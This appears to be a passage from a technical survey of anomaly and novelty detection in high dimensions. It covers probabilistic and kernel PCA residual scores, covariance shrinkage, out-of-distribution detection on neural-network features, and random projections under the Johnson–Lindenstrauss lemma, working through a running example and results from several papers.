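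Probabilistic PCA, which Tipping and Bishop introduced in 1999, turns the two scores into one. It assumes that each observation arises as

$$x = m + Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, I_k), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I_d).$$

Here the $d \times k$ matrix $W$ spreads $k$ hidden causes over the measurements, and $\varepsilon$ is noise of equal size in all directions. The data then have covariance $WW^\top + \sigma^2 I$. When maximum likelihood fits this model, the $k$ leading directions keep their own variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$, and every other direction gets the same variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of the discarded eigenvalues. A Gaussian log-density divides each squared coordinate by its variance. The discarded coordinates share one variance, so their terms add up to $Q/\sigma^2$:

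$$-2\log p(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{z_j^2}{\lambda_j} + \frac{Q(x)}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant} = T^2(x) + \frac{Q(x)}{\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$ in the running example, the scores are as follows.

| Score | Average normal point | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T^2$ | 5 | 0 | 400 |
| $Q$ | 0.95 | 4 | 0 |
| $T^2 + Q/\sigma^2$ | 100 | 400 | 400 |

The combined score catches both anomalies. In this example it equals the full Mahalanobis distance, because the 95 small variances are equal, but it requires estimating only six variances instead of a hundred. With 110 normal examples, the probabilistic PCA score averages about 111 on new normal points, compared with 1,375 for the full Mahalanobis distance.

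Thresholding the scores separately sometimes works better than adding them. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, separate thresholds detect the milder anomaly from the first section, a shift of 4 standard deviations along one large axis, about 65% of the time. The combined score detects it only 11% of the time because it includes the noise of the 95 small axes. For a fault that moves all 100 axes by half a standard deviation, the combined score has the higher detection rate, 26% against 19%. Separate thresholds are therefore the better choice for an analyst who expects each fault to affect only the large axes or only the small ones.

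### Four kinds of point

Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden devised a plot of the two distances for their 2005 method of robust PCA. This outlier map puts the square root of $T^2$ on the horizontal axis and the square root of $Q$ on the vertical axis. A cutoff on each axis divides the plot into four areas:

- Regular points are close to the mean within the subspace and close to the subspace itself.
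- Good leverage points lie near the subspace but far from the mean. B is one of them.
- Orthogonal outliers, such as A, are far from the subspace, but their projections are ordinary.
- Bad leverage points are far away in both respects, as a point would be that combined B's displacement with A's.

The names come from regression, where a distant point has leverage over the fitted line. A leverage point is called "good" because it lies on the fitted subspace and doesn't tilt it. The word is misleading for novelty detection, since B is as anomalous as A.

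Robust PCA addresses another problem: the supposedly normal training examples may contain anomalies. Suppose that one of 1,000 training examples lies 200 units from the mean along A's axis. That point raises the variance along the axis from 0.01 to about 40. The five large axes now hold only 92% of the total variance, so the 95% rule keeps A's axis as a sixth component. When A is tested, its residual is practically zero because its axis has been kept, and its $T^2$ is about 0.1 because the variance along that axis is inflated, so neither score flags it. Robust PCA avoids this by fitting the mean and the subspace to the most tightly grouped part of the data, then measuring all the points against that fit.

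### Tight relations among loose ones

The combination can still miss a large shift along a discarded direction with very low variance, because $Q$ measures residuals in ordinary units, not standard deviations. Suppose one of the 95 discarded directions, perhaps the difference between two sensors that agree almost perfectly, has a standard deviation of 0.001 instead of 0.1. A shift of 0.05 along it is 50 standard deviations and would add 2,500 to the full Mahalanobis distance. It adds nothing to $T^2$ and only 0.0025 to $Q$, whose standard deviation among normal points is 0.14. Probabilistic PCA does no better. It assigns this direction the average variance of about 0.01, so the shift adds 0.25 to a score with a standard deviation of 14.

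A shift has to add about 0.35 to $Q$ to bring an otherwise average normal point up to the 1% threshold. This requires a shift of 0.59 units in any discarded direction, which is 6 standard deviations along an ordinary small axis and 590 along the tight one. The residual score is therefore better suited to faults of roughly known physical size than to faults that break the most exact relations.

PCA drops directions whose variance is small compared with the leading ones, and the pooled residual then underweights those whose variance is small compared with the other discarded directions. This matters most when the discarded eigenvalues span several orders of magnitude. On MVTec AD, Rippel and colleagues found useful information even in the last 0.01% of the variance, which would contribute very little to a pooled residual. An analyst with enough data can split the discarded components into bands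 of similar variance and compute a separate $Q$ for each band. In the extreme case, each band holds one component, and the sum of the standardized scores is again the full Mahalanobis distance, which needs just as much data as before.

### Directions that never varied in training

Thirty examples vary in at most 29 directions. In the running example, the other 71 directions have an estimated variance of zero, although the true variance is at least 0.01 in every direction. On average, about three quarters of A's squared displacement falls in these 71 directions.

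The estimated covariance doesn't show how much normal points vary in the unseen directions, because its variances there are zero. If the detector uses those zeros, any movement in these directions gets an infinite score, and it flags every new normal point. If it ignores these directions, as happens when software replaces the missing inverse with a pseudo-inverse, a point can move any distance along them without changing its score. Neither choice makes much sense here, because new normal points have an average squared length of about 0.9 in the unseen directions, while A has about 3. To use that difference, the detector needs a nonzero variance for these directions.

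Covariance shrinkage, which Rippel and colleagues used to keep their matrix invertible, supplies one. With $S$ for the estimated covariance, the shrunken version is

$$\hat\Sigma_\gamma = (1-\gamma)S + \gamma\,\bar\lambda\, I, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{1}{d}\operatorname{tr}(S).$$

Every unseen direction gets the variance $\gamma\bar\lambda$. The average variance $\bar\lambda$ is about 5 in the running example, almost entirely because of the five large axes. So even a mixing weight $\gamma$ of 1% sets the unseen variances to 0.05, five times the true value.

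The Ledoit–Wolf rule, a standard automatic choice, picks the weight that minimizes the expected squared error of the whole covariance matrix. Errors in the large entries dominate that criterion. For 30 examples, the ideal weight is about 18%, which gives the unseen directions a variance of 0.90, ninety times too large. A then scores about 4, while a new normal point averages about 9, so the detector misses A. With 1,000 examples, the ideal weight falls to 0.6%, and A is easy to detect again.

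Probabilistic PCA gives a much better estimate here because it averages only over the discarded directions. With 30 examples and five components, it estimates $\sigma^2$ at about 0.008, so A scores about 480 and a new normal point about 150. This accuracy depends on the discarded variances being equal and the analyst having chosen the right number of components, as in this example. It is safer to choose the $\gamma$ that maximizes the likelihood of held-out normal examples, because that likelihood falls sharply when the variance is ninety times too large.

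Variance can be missing even when there are plenty of examples. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) examined the features of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The features from one 512-dimensional layer had rank 85, leaving 427 directions without variance. More photographs of the same kind would probably not have added variance in those directions. If an image moves the features along one of them, that is strong evidence that the image is novel. But some of these directions may belong to units that never respond to any image, and those directions can't reveal novelty.

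### Residuals of neural-network features

Ndiour and colleagues also compared the two parts of the score on real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each class in the PCA-reduced space and used its log-likelihood as one score and the reconstruction error as the other. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, or photographs of house numbers, and the outliers came from other image collections.

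In the layer with rank 85, the reconstruction error separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 95.0% for the likelihood. In another layer of the same network, the AUROC was 48.5% for the reconstruction error, slightly worse than chance, and 88.8% for the likelihood. A likely reason is that only 17 directions remained for the residual in that layer. Keeping 99.5% of the variance took 239 of its 256 dimensions, compared with 29 of 512 in the rank-85 layer.

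The likelihood on the retained part did better than the reconstruction error in 15 of the 20 combinations of layer and outlier collection. An analyst with only normal images could not have known which score to trust in a given layer. The comparison also slightly overstated how well both scores work, since Ndiour and colleagues used a separate set of outlier images to choose how much variance to keep.

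The plain residual did badly on larger collections. The standard test uses a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet to detect images of plants and animals, scenes and textures from four other collections. In *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) set out to explain an earlier finding that the PCA reconstruction error of the last-layer features is nearly useless for this task. They extended the explanation in a longer paper with the same main title (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025).

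They attribute this to novel images tending to produce feature vectors of a different length from those of normal images, which gives the two groups different means. PCA subtracts the normal mean from every vector, and the resulting offset distorts the residuals of the novel ones. More simply, a residual can't be longer than the centred vector, so novel images whose vectors lie close to the normal mean have small residuals, whatever direction the centred vectors point in.

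The remedy is to rescale every feature vector to length one before fitting PCA. Dividing the residual by the vector's length afterwards is apparently not enough. The 2023 study that reported the failure tried this and, according to Fang and colleagues, still found the result too weak to use alone.

Rescaling is a simple case of kernel PCA, which applies a nonlinear map $\Phi$ to the features and then runs ordinary PCA on the mapped vectors. The kernel $k(a,b)$ is the inner product of $\Phi(a)$ and $\Phi(b)$, and rescaling gives the cosine kernel. The second kernel used is the Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$, where $\gamma$ now sets how quickly similarity decreases with distance.

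The exact map for a Gaussian kernel has infinitely many dimensions, so the 2025 paper approximates it in two ways. One computes 4,096 cosines of randomly chosen combinations of the features. The other, the Nyström method, describes each image by its similarity to 2,048 selected training images, called landmarks. The paper compares the variants on ResNet-50. The last column gives the share of novel images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones.

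| Features before PCA | AUROC | Novel images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.5% | 84.4% |
| Gaussian kernel, random cosines | 50.6% | 94.9% |
| Rescaled | 83.9% | 58.4% |
| Rescaled, then Gaussian kernel, random cosines | 87.5% | 48.6% |
| Rescaled, then Gaussian kernel, landmarks | 91.0% | 38.2% |

Rescaling alone accounts for 26 of the 34 points gained. The Gaussian kernel helped only after rescaling and performed at chance without it. Even the best version accepted more than a third of the novel images. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. With rescaling alone, the AUROC was 98.3% for textures and 73.8% for Places, a collection of scenes.

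The choice of landmarks accounts for the rise from 87.5% to 91.0%. Fang and colleagues picked the training images on which the classifier was least confident, expecting these to mark the edge of the normal data. Landmarks drawn at random gave 87.2%, about the same as random cosines, and the most confident images gave 83.8%. The best result thus uses what the classifier learned from labels as well as the shape of the normal data.

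A Gaussian kernel should also help with B. A point far from all the training points has a similarity close to zero with each of them, so the components fitted to those points reconstruct almost none of it, and its residual is close to the maximum. In principle, the region of low error is then no longer an endless tube. Rescaling to unit length undoes part of this, because vectors that point the same way become identical whatever their lengths. If the mean of the running example is at the origin, B becomes a unit vector along a large axis, just like a normal point on that axis.

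The kernel width, set by $\gamma$, is also hard to choose. If $\gamma$ is too large, all the mapped points are nearly perpendicular to one another and PCA finds no structure. If it is too small, the method behaves like plain PCA. Fang and colleagues recommend careful tuning, but normal examples alone aren't enough to determine which width best separates them from unseen anomalies.

The benefit also depends on the network. On a vision transformer pretrained on a larger image collection, the two Gaussian versions reached 87.3% and 88.9%, while a Mahalanobis score reached 90.7%. The same Mahalanobis score reached only 55.5% on ResNet-50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier had found a similar dependence.

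The plain residual is more useful when combined with another score than it is alone. ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values and then measures the classifier's confidence, had an AUROC of 92.95% on ResNet-50. Multiplying its score by one built from the length-adjusted PCA residual raised this to 95.76%. Using the Gaussian kernel residual instead raised it to 95.98% with random cosines and 96.79% with the landmark version. The random-cosine kernel improved on the PCA residual by only about 0.2 points when combined with ReAct, compared with 30 points on its own. The confidence score presumably detects many of the images that the residual misses, much as $T^2$ does for $Q$.

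### One normal photograph

The residual works much better on industrial defects. *SubspaceAD* (Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev, 2026) describes a detector that can learn from a single defect-free photograph. The detector uses an unmodified copy of DINOv2, a large network trained on varied images without labels. DINOv2 divides each photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers, which the detector averages over seven of the network's middle layers.

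To get more variety, they added 30 rotated copies of the photograph. At a resolution of 672 pixels, each of the 31 images has 2,304 patches, which gives about 71,000 vectors in total. These overlap heavily in content, so they provide much less information than 71,000 independent examples would. They fitted PCA to the vectors, kept 99% of the variance and scored each patch of a test image by its squared residual. An image's score is the average of the highest 1% of its patch scores.

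With one normal photograph per category, the residual reached an AUROC of 97.1% on MVTec AD and 93.2% on VisA, a second collection of industrial photographs. AnomalyDINO, which stores the patches and looks up the nearest one, reached 96.6% and 87.4%. With all the normal photographs, the two methods were about equal on MVTec AD (99.2% for the residual and 99.5% for AnomalyDINO), and the residual was slightly ahead on VisA. For these defects, a subspace captured most of the information about normal appearance needed for detection.

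The choice of variance threshold hardly mattered between 95% and 99%, but at 100% the one-photograph AUROC fell to 45.6% on MVTec AD and 35.3% on VisA. This drop would occur wherever the anomalies were, because when PCA keeps every component, the residual of every patch is zero apart from rounding error. It therefore can't confirm that the anomalies lie mainly in the residual subspace, although Lendering and colleagues take it as confirmation. A proper test would score the retained part separately, as Rippel and colleagues did. The high AUROC at 99% does show that many defects leave a trace in the last 1% of the variance, but not how many would also be visible in the other 99%.

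The paper motivates its score with the probabilistic PCA model but uses only the residual term. A patch can therefore move any distance within the retained subspace without raising its score, as B does. Whether this hurts detection depends on which variations PCA has learned to retain. In the transistor category of MVTec AD, a rotated part is a defect, so the main test left out the rotated copies for that category. When the researchers put them back, the one-photograph AUROC for transistors fell from 96.6% to 89.1%, though that figure varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The drop was clearer in a measure of how well the detector's outlines overlapped the true defect regions, which fell from 68.9% to 62.6%. The rotated copies had made rotation part of normal variation, so the residual could no longer register it.

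A missing transistor is hard to detect for a different reason. It exposes the bare circuit board, and each patch of bare board looks normal. Only its position is wrong, and a score computed patch by patch doesn't account for where each patch belongs. Performance was also weaker where normal items vary a lot, with a one-photograph AUROC of 80.4% in one category of loose macaroni.

Lendering and colleagues also fitted PCA to the unlabelled test images, including those with defects. Robust PCA is designed to guard against this kind of contamination, yet ordinary PCA still reached an AUROC of 96.6% on MVTec AD and 94.1% on VisA. Even in a defective image, most patches are normal, and the defects vary, so no single kind adds enough variance to get its own component. A defect that recurred in the same form across many images would be a bigger problem, since PCA might well retain it.

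The best layers for detecting these defects differ from those for the ImageNet task. On VisA with four normal photographs, averaging the middle layers gave 94.1%, against 89.3% for the last layer alone. When kernel PCA with random cosines was used with ResNet-50 to detect images from other collections, it reached 67.4% on an early layer and 87.5% on the last. Small surface flaws show up in features that still describe local detail, while a different kind of scene is easier to recognize in features that describe the whole image.

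### Learning the subspace from outliers

All these methods fit the subspace to normal data and rely on anomalies falling outside it. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used examples of outliers to shape the subspace. That goes beyond novelty detection as defined here, but it helps show how much the plain residual loses when the subspace is fitted without examples of anomalies.

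Their method, RecOE, learns one subspace for normal features and another for the outlier examples, after rescaling all features to length one. Training adjusts both subspaces and the network together. It rewards a small residual for each example in its own subspace, penalizes a residual below a set margin in the other one, and discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. The final score compares the squared residuals:

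$$S(x) = Q_{\text{out}}(x) - Q_{\text{normal}}(x).$$

A low value means that the outlier subspace reconstructs the image better than the normal one does.

With ImageNet as normal data, RecOE reached an AUROC of 91.1%, compared with 57.4% for plain PCA and 88.1% for a Mahalanobis score on rescaled features. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 98.7%, 74.8% and 95.9%. Ordinary outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to be unsure about example outliers, reached 81.6% on ImageNet and 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

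Rescaling accounts for most of the improvement on ImageNet, raising plain PCA from 57.4% to 83.9%. Learning the two subspaces while leaving the network unchanged gives 88.2%, and the full method, which also adjusts the network, gives 91.1%. Learning only the normal subspace with the same training gives 90.6%, so the second subspace adds half a point.

RecOE outperformed the Mahalanobis score on rescaled features when novel images closely resembled the normal ones (88.5% against 81.5%), but was slightly behind on more distant images (93.6% against 94.8%). Its results also depend on which outliers are available for training. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet categories as normal data and 800 others as outlier examples, RecOE's AUROC was 80.8%, five points below ordinary outlier exposure. It did, however, accept fewer novel images at the usual 95% setting.

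The training outliers matter, probably because the formula subtracts one residual from the other. An image unlike both the normal examples and the training outliers has a large residual in each subspace, and the two can cancel. Its score may then be no lower than that of a mildly unusual normal image, even though its normal residual alone would have flagged it.

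## Random projections and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss guarantee

PCA lets the variance of the normal data decide which directions survive. A random projection doesn't look at the data at all. The analyst fills a $k \times d$ matrix $R$ with independent draws from a standard normal distribution and maps each centred point $u$ to

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\,R u.$$

The analyst can draw a random projection matrix before collecting any data. In 1984 Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed that such a projection still approximately preserves all the distances between points in a finite set. *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms* (Freksen, 2021) surveys this result and its many later versions.

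### The lemma and its proof

Take any $n$ points, in any number of dimensions, and any distortion $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. According to the lemma, there is a map $f$ into $k$ dimensions, with $k$ proportional to $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$, such that every pair of points satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert x-y\rVert^2.$$

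The proof begins with a single pair. Let $u = x - y$. Each coordinate of $Ru$ is a sum of independent normal variables weighted by the entries of $u$, so it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance $\lVert u\rVert^2$. Squaring the $k$ coordinates, adding them up and dividing by $k$ gives

$$\lVert z\rVert^2 = \lVert u\rVert^2\,\frac{\chi^2_k}{k},$$

where $\chi^2_k$ is a chi-squared variable with $k$ degrees of freedom. The squared length is therefore right on average, with a relative standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$. Neither the direction of $u$ nor the original dimension $d$ affects the result. A standard bound on the tails of the chi-squared distribution then gives

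$$\Pr\bigl(\text{relative error} > \varepsilon\bigr) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{2}\Bigl(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}\Bigr)\right).$$

Now choose

$$k \;\ge\; \frac{4\ln n}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The probability of failure for one pair is then at most $2/n^2$. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs fails can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities. That sum is at most $1 - 1/n$. Since this is less than 1, some matrix preserves all the distances, which proves the lemma.

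The guaranteed success rate is only $1/n$, but the tail bound is loose. For 10,000 points and a distortion of 0.1, exact chi-squared tails give at most about a 3% chance of any failure. Freksen notes that an analyst who already has the data can also check the distances and draw a new matrix if necessary.

### How many dimensions it takes

scikit-learn's *johnson_lindenstrauss_min_dim*, a function in a widely used Python library, computes this sufficient dimension. The formula gives the following values.

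| Points | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 442 | 7,894 | about 742,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 663 | 11,841 | 1,112,658 |

The guarantee is useless for the running example, which has only 100 dimensions, because it requires 442 even if the analyst tolerates errors of 50% in squared distances. It is valuable for data with a million dimensions, such as counts of words and phrases in documents. An analyst with 10,000 documents could project them onto fewer than 1% as many dimensions and still preserve every squared distance to within 10%. Going from 10,000 documents to a million raises the required number of dimensions by only half, but reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% multiplies it by 94.

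In general, no other map would need far fewer dimensions. According to Freksen, Larsen and Nelson proved in 2017 that, for almost the entire range of $\varepsilon$, some sets of $n$ points need this many dimensions up to a constant factor, even if the map is nonlinear. Fewer dimensions can be enough when the data have special structure. If all the data lie in a $t$-dimensional subspace, on the order of $t\ln(t/\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions are enough to preserve every distance within the subspace, however many points there are. This helps less with novelty detection, because an anomaly may well lie outside the subspace.

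### What the guarantee covers for a new point

A novelty detector has to score points that were not in the training set. If a new point doesn't depend on the matrix $R$, the projection distorts each of its $n$ distances to the training points by more than the allowed error with probability at most $2/n^2$. All $n$ distances are therefore within the allowed error with probability at least $1 - 2/n$, which is 99.98% for 10,000 training points.

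The argument does not require the new point to resemble the training data, so the guarantee covers anomalies as well as normal points. PCA does not have this property because it minimizes the average squared residual over normal data only. Freksen describes this as the difference between average and worst-case distortion.

The failure probabilities add up over many new points. With 10,000 training points, the bound guarantees nothing after 5,000 new ones if all their distances must be preserved at once. An analyst who expects to score a million points can choose $k$ for a million, which requires only 11,841 dimensions instead of 7,894 at a distortion of 0.1.

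The independence condition matters more than the number of points. A matrix with 7,894 rows and a million columns discards 992,106 directions, but a point that arises independently of the matrix almost never differs from other points only in those directions. The guarantee doesn't apply to a point that someone chose after seeing the matrix or the scores it produces.

### Distances in which A was never visible

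The lemma bounds the distortion of Euclidean distances, but some anomalies, such as anomaly A in the running example, don't stand out in Euclidean distance even before projection. Suppose the detector has 10,000 training examples and scores a point by its squared distance to the nearest one, using all 100 dimensions.

A sits exactly at the mean on the five large axes, where training points are densest. Those axes contribute about 7.3 to its squared nearest-neighbour distance. The small axes contribute 4.95 on average, of which 4 is A's own displacement, so A scores about 12. A fresh normal point averages about 26. Only 1.9 of this comes from the small axes, and nearly all the rest reflects how thinly 10,000 points cover five dimensions with a standard deviation of 10 each. Roughly three normal points in four score higher than A. (B scores more than 20,000.)

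A projection that preserved these distances perfectly would also preserve A's ordinary score. By the lemma, the detector will do about as well after the projection as before, so the guarantee doesn't help with an anomaly that the detector could not detect before.

Random projection makes distances quicker to compute, but because it approximately preserves them, it doesn't cure their concentration, which makes them less informative in high dimensions. *Good and Bad Neighborhood Approximations for Outlier Detection Ensembles* (Kirner, Schubert and Zimek, 2017) makes this point about concentration, following earlier work by Kabán. If a point's nearest neighbour is only 5% closer than a typical training point, it will be about 5% closer after the projection, give or take the distortion. A distortion of 0.1 may then change which point is nearest.

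### Whitening before projecting

An obvious fix for the running example is to whiten the data first. In whitened coordinates, every direction has variance one, and Euclidean distance from the mean is the Mahalanobis distance. A and B both lie 20 units from the mean, a squared distance of 400.

A random matrix with perpendicular rows of unit length projects the whitened data to 20 dimensions. On average the projection keeps 20/100 of any squared displacement, so A's squared score averages 80. For normal points the squared score follows a chi-squared distribution with 20 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 6. A threshold of 37.6 gives 1% false alarms. A's squared score has a standard deviation of 22 across random matrices, but only about 1.4% of matrices would leave it below the threshold. The same numbers hold for B.

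To whiten the data, though, the analyst needs the full covariance matrix, because A's direction is one of the 95 with the smallest variances. Estimating that matrix is the problem the projection was supposed to avoid, and projecting after whitening doesn't correct the estimation error. With 110 examples, the average squared distance of a new normal point is inflated to 1,375. Projecting to 20 dimensions reduces it only to 275, when it should be 20.

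### Whitening after projecting

It is often better to project the raw data to 20 dimensions first, then estimate the $20 \times 20$ covariance matrix and compute the Mahalanobis distance in that space. With 110 examples, the squared distance of a fresh normal point then averages 25 instead of 20, a modest error that the analyst can correct using held-out examples.

A remains detectable after the projection, although it is hidden in any single projected coordinate. There, A is displaced by about 0.2, while normal data have a standard deviation of about 2.2, nearly all of it from the large axes. But the five large axes can fill only five of the 20 projected dimensions. In the other 15, which are combinations of the projected coordinates, the large axes' contributions cancel and only the small axes remain, so A stands out. The Mahalanobis distance automatically gives these combinations more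 weight.

With a known covariance, B keeps almost all of its 400 under this scheme. The 95 small axes share the remaining 15 dimensions, so A keeps 15/95 of its 400 on average, or about 63. That is lower than the 80 from whitening first, and about one projection matrix in ten leaves A below the 1% threshold. The projection also needs well more dimensions than the data have dominant directions. With $k = 5$, the large axes would take up every projected dimension and A would almost always go undetected.

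A nearest-neighbour detector that uses plain distances in the projected space gets none of this benefit, because a detector has to account for the covariance of the 20 coordinates to use the trace of A in them.

### A residual test on compressed data

Ding and Kolaczyk (2011), in *A Compressed PCA Subspace Method for Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, worked out how much a random projection weakens a detector that uses the PCA residual. Their motivating example was internet traffic, where a network operator who wanted to monitor individual addresses might have billions of dimensions, far too many for PCA, and might not be allowed to share the original data. A random projection helps with both problems.

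Their method projects the data from $d$ to $k$ dimensions with a Gaussian matrix, runs PCA in the smaller space, removes the $r$ leading components and takes the squared length of what remains. They assumed Gaussian data with a few large eigenvalues and the rest equal to one. The compression ratio is $\kappa = d/k$. If $r$ is at least the number of large eigenvalues and each of them exceeds $1 + \sqrt{\kappa}$, the compressed residual $Q^*$ has nearly the same mean on normal data as the original $Q$, but about $\kappa + 1$ times the variance.

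(Part of this increase comes from the Gaussian matrix itself, whose rows are only roughly perpendicular. At $\kappa = 1$, where the projection removes nothing, the variance still doubles. With perpendicular rows of equal length, the factor would be about $\kappa$.)

An anomaly that shifts the mean by $\gamma$ along one of the residual directions adds about $\gamma^2$ to both versions of the score, but it has to stand out against more noise in the compressed one. With $c_\alpha$ as in the threshold for $Q$, the detection rate is approximately

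$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2/\sqrt{\kappa+1} \;-\; c_\alpha\sqrt{2(d-r)}}{\sqrt{2(d-r)+4\gamma^2}}\right).$$

Setting $\kappa = 0$ gives the detection rate for the uncompressed test. For 10,000 original dimensions, 30 components removed and a 5% false-alarm rate, the formula gives the following detection rates.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Uncompressed | 2,000 dimensions | 500 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
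| 20 | 87% | 32% | 16% |
| 30 | >99.9% | 81% | 41% |
| 40 | >99.9% | 99.5% | 76% |

Random projection loses little detection power for anomalies that the full-dimensional test catches easily, but the loss is severe for those near the test's limit. In 10,000 dimensions, even a shift of 20 standard deviations can be near that limit, because the test also includes the noise from almost all the other dimensions.

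Ding and Kolaczyk checked the approximations by simulating data with 10,000 dimensions and five large eigenvalues between 10 and 50. At 20-fold compression, the variance ratio averaged 20.9, against a predicted 21. At 100-fold compression, it averaged 96.2 against a predicted 101, and the mean was also about 6% too low. At that compression, the smallest of the five eigenvalues no longer met the condition, since 10 is less than $1 + \sqrt{100} = 11$. In a second set of simulations, with a shifted mean, the predicted detection rates were mostly close to the simulated ones. The errors were largest for medium-sized anomalies at moderate to high compression.

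In a reported test on archived internet traffic, the compressed method had almost 70% of the power of the uncompressed one at reasonable levels of compression. That is encouraging, although losing about 30% of the uncompressed method's detections would be a serious problem in some applications.

Here too the covariance must be estimated from data, but only in the projected space. Ding and Kolaczyk prove that the results hold to the same order of accuracy with an estimated covariance, as long as the number of examples is at least $k$. An analyst with few normal examples therefore has to choose a small $k$, which raises $\kappa$ and lowers the detection rate.

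In the running example, projecting to 20 dimensions and removing five components leaves A with an average residual of about 3, compared with 4 in the original space. Residuals for normal points average 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.95 and 0.14 in the original space. A remains detectable with most projection matrices, but by a smaller margin. B still has almost no residual.

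### Finding neighbours for local outlier scores

Random projection can also be used only to search for neighbours. The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, so a point near a tight cluster can count as an outlier even if its distances would be ordinary elsewhere. Most of the computation goes into finding the neighbours, which took over 98% of the running time when Kirner and colleagues timed a linear scan of 75,000 images.

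De Vries, Chawla and Houle (2010), in *Finding local anomalies in very high dimensional space*, introduced a method called projection-indexed nearest neighbours, or PINN, to speed up this search. It has three steps:

1. Project all the points to a lower dimension at random and build a spatial index there.
2. For each point, use the index to fetch more neighbours than the score needs.
3. Compute the original distances to these candidates, keep the closest ones and calculate LOF from them.

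Schubert's *PINN* documents an implementation in the data-mining toolkit ELKI. The user sets the number of projected dimensions, the sparsity of the projection matrix and a multiplier for the number of candidates. With a multiplier of 3, a search for 20 neighbours would fetch 60 candidates and keep the nearest 20.

The extra candidates allow for distortion. A true neighbour may drop from 10th place to 35th after the projection, but it remains among the 60, and the third step restores its correct distance. If the method misses a neighbour, it substitutes a more distant point, so a point's neighbour distances can be too large but never too small.

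De Vries and colleagues tested PINN on real datasets with up to 300,000 points and 102,600 dimensions. They report that it outperformed plain random projection and PCA at measuring LOF. The extended journal version, *Density-preserving projections for large-scale local anomaly detection* (de Vries, Chawla and Houle, 2012), adds that PINN keeps an advantage over a specialized index for high-dimensional data. The lemma is useful for data of this size. For 300,000 points, it guarantees a distortion of at most 0.1 with about 10,800 dimensions, roughly a ninth of 102,600, and a distortion of at most 0.5 with about 600.

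*On the Design of Scalable Outlier Detection Methods* (2024) reports that nearest-neighbour and LOF scores remain robust when the approximate neighbourhoods are far from the exact ones, so exact neighbours may not be necessary.

PINN approximates LOF in the original space, so it can't detect anomalies that LOF misses. On the raw data of the running example, A is only about 15% farther from its nearest neighbour than a training point near the mean is from its own, a difference well within the ordinary scatter of such distances. Whitening would help here as well, with the drawback already described.

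### SUOD

*SUOD* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that speeds up the training and use of many outlier detectors at once. One of its three parts gives each detector its own random projection of the data. The paper's tests compare random projection with PCA under the same conditions, though they don't exactly match novelty detection because the detectors learn from unlabelled data that include the outliers.

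Zhao and colleagues ran three detectors on four datasets and reduced the number of dimensions by a third. The nearest-neighbour detector used distances, LOF used local densities, and angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) used the variation in the angles between a point and pairs of other points. The table gives the AUROC without projection, after PCA and after Gaussian random projection.

| Dataset | Nearest neighbours | LOF | ABOD |
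|---|---|---|---|
| Cardio | 71 / 73 / 74% | 55 / 56 / 60% | 59 / 59 / 62% |
| MNIST | 84 / 84 / 84% | 68 / 67 / 70% | 80 / 81 / 80% |
| Satellite | 67 / 67 / 68% | 55 / 54 / 54% | 59 / 62 / 64% |
| Satimage-2 | 94 / 94 / 94% | 54 / 52 / 52% | 85 / 88 / 91% |

The random projection raised AUROC by an average of just under two points over the original data and did at least as well as PCA in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues conclude that PCA is unsuited to the task because it does worse than no projection, but their evidence is three LOF results with losses of one or two points. Across the whole table, PCA did about half a point better than no projection. The paper gives no standard errors for these comparisons, so most of the differences may be noise.

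The paper also tested keeping a random selection of the original features, which did clearly worse on MNIST. The AUROC fell to 77% for nearest neighbours, 63% for LOF and 74% for ABOD. The selection drops a third of the features entirely, whereas a random projection of the same size keeps part of every feature.

The lemma can't explain these results. Cardio has 1,831 points and 21 features, which the system reduced to 14. For that many points, the lemma requires about 360 dimensions even at a distortion of 0.5. With 14 dimensions, a squared distance has a relative standard deviation of 38%. The detectors evidently tolerate large errors in individual distances, at least on these datasets and with such mild compression. The distance bound requires a large enough $k$. Fewer points mean fewer distances to preserve, so the paper is wrong to caution that the bound fails if there are too few samples.

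Random projection and PCA both sped up the nearest-neighbour detector. On MNIST, it took 7.1 seconds on the original data, 4.2 after random projection and 3.9 after PCA. Random projection should have a larger advantage when $d$ is so large that computing the principal components becomes slow.

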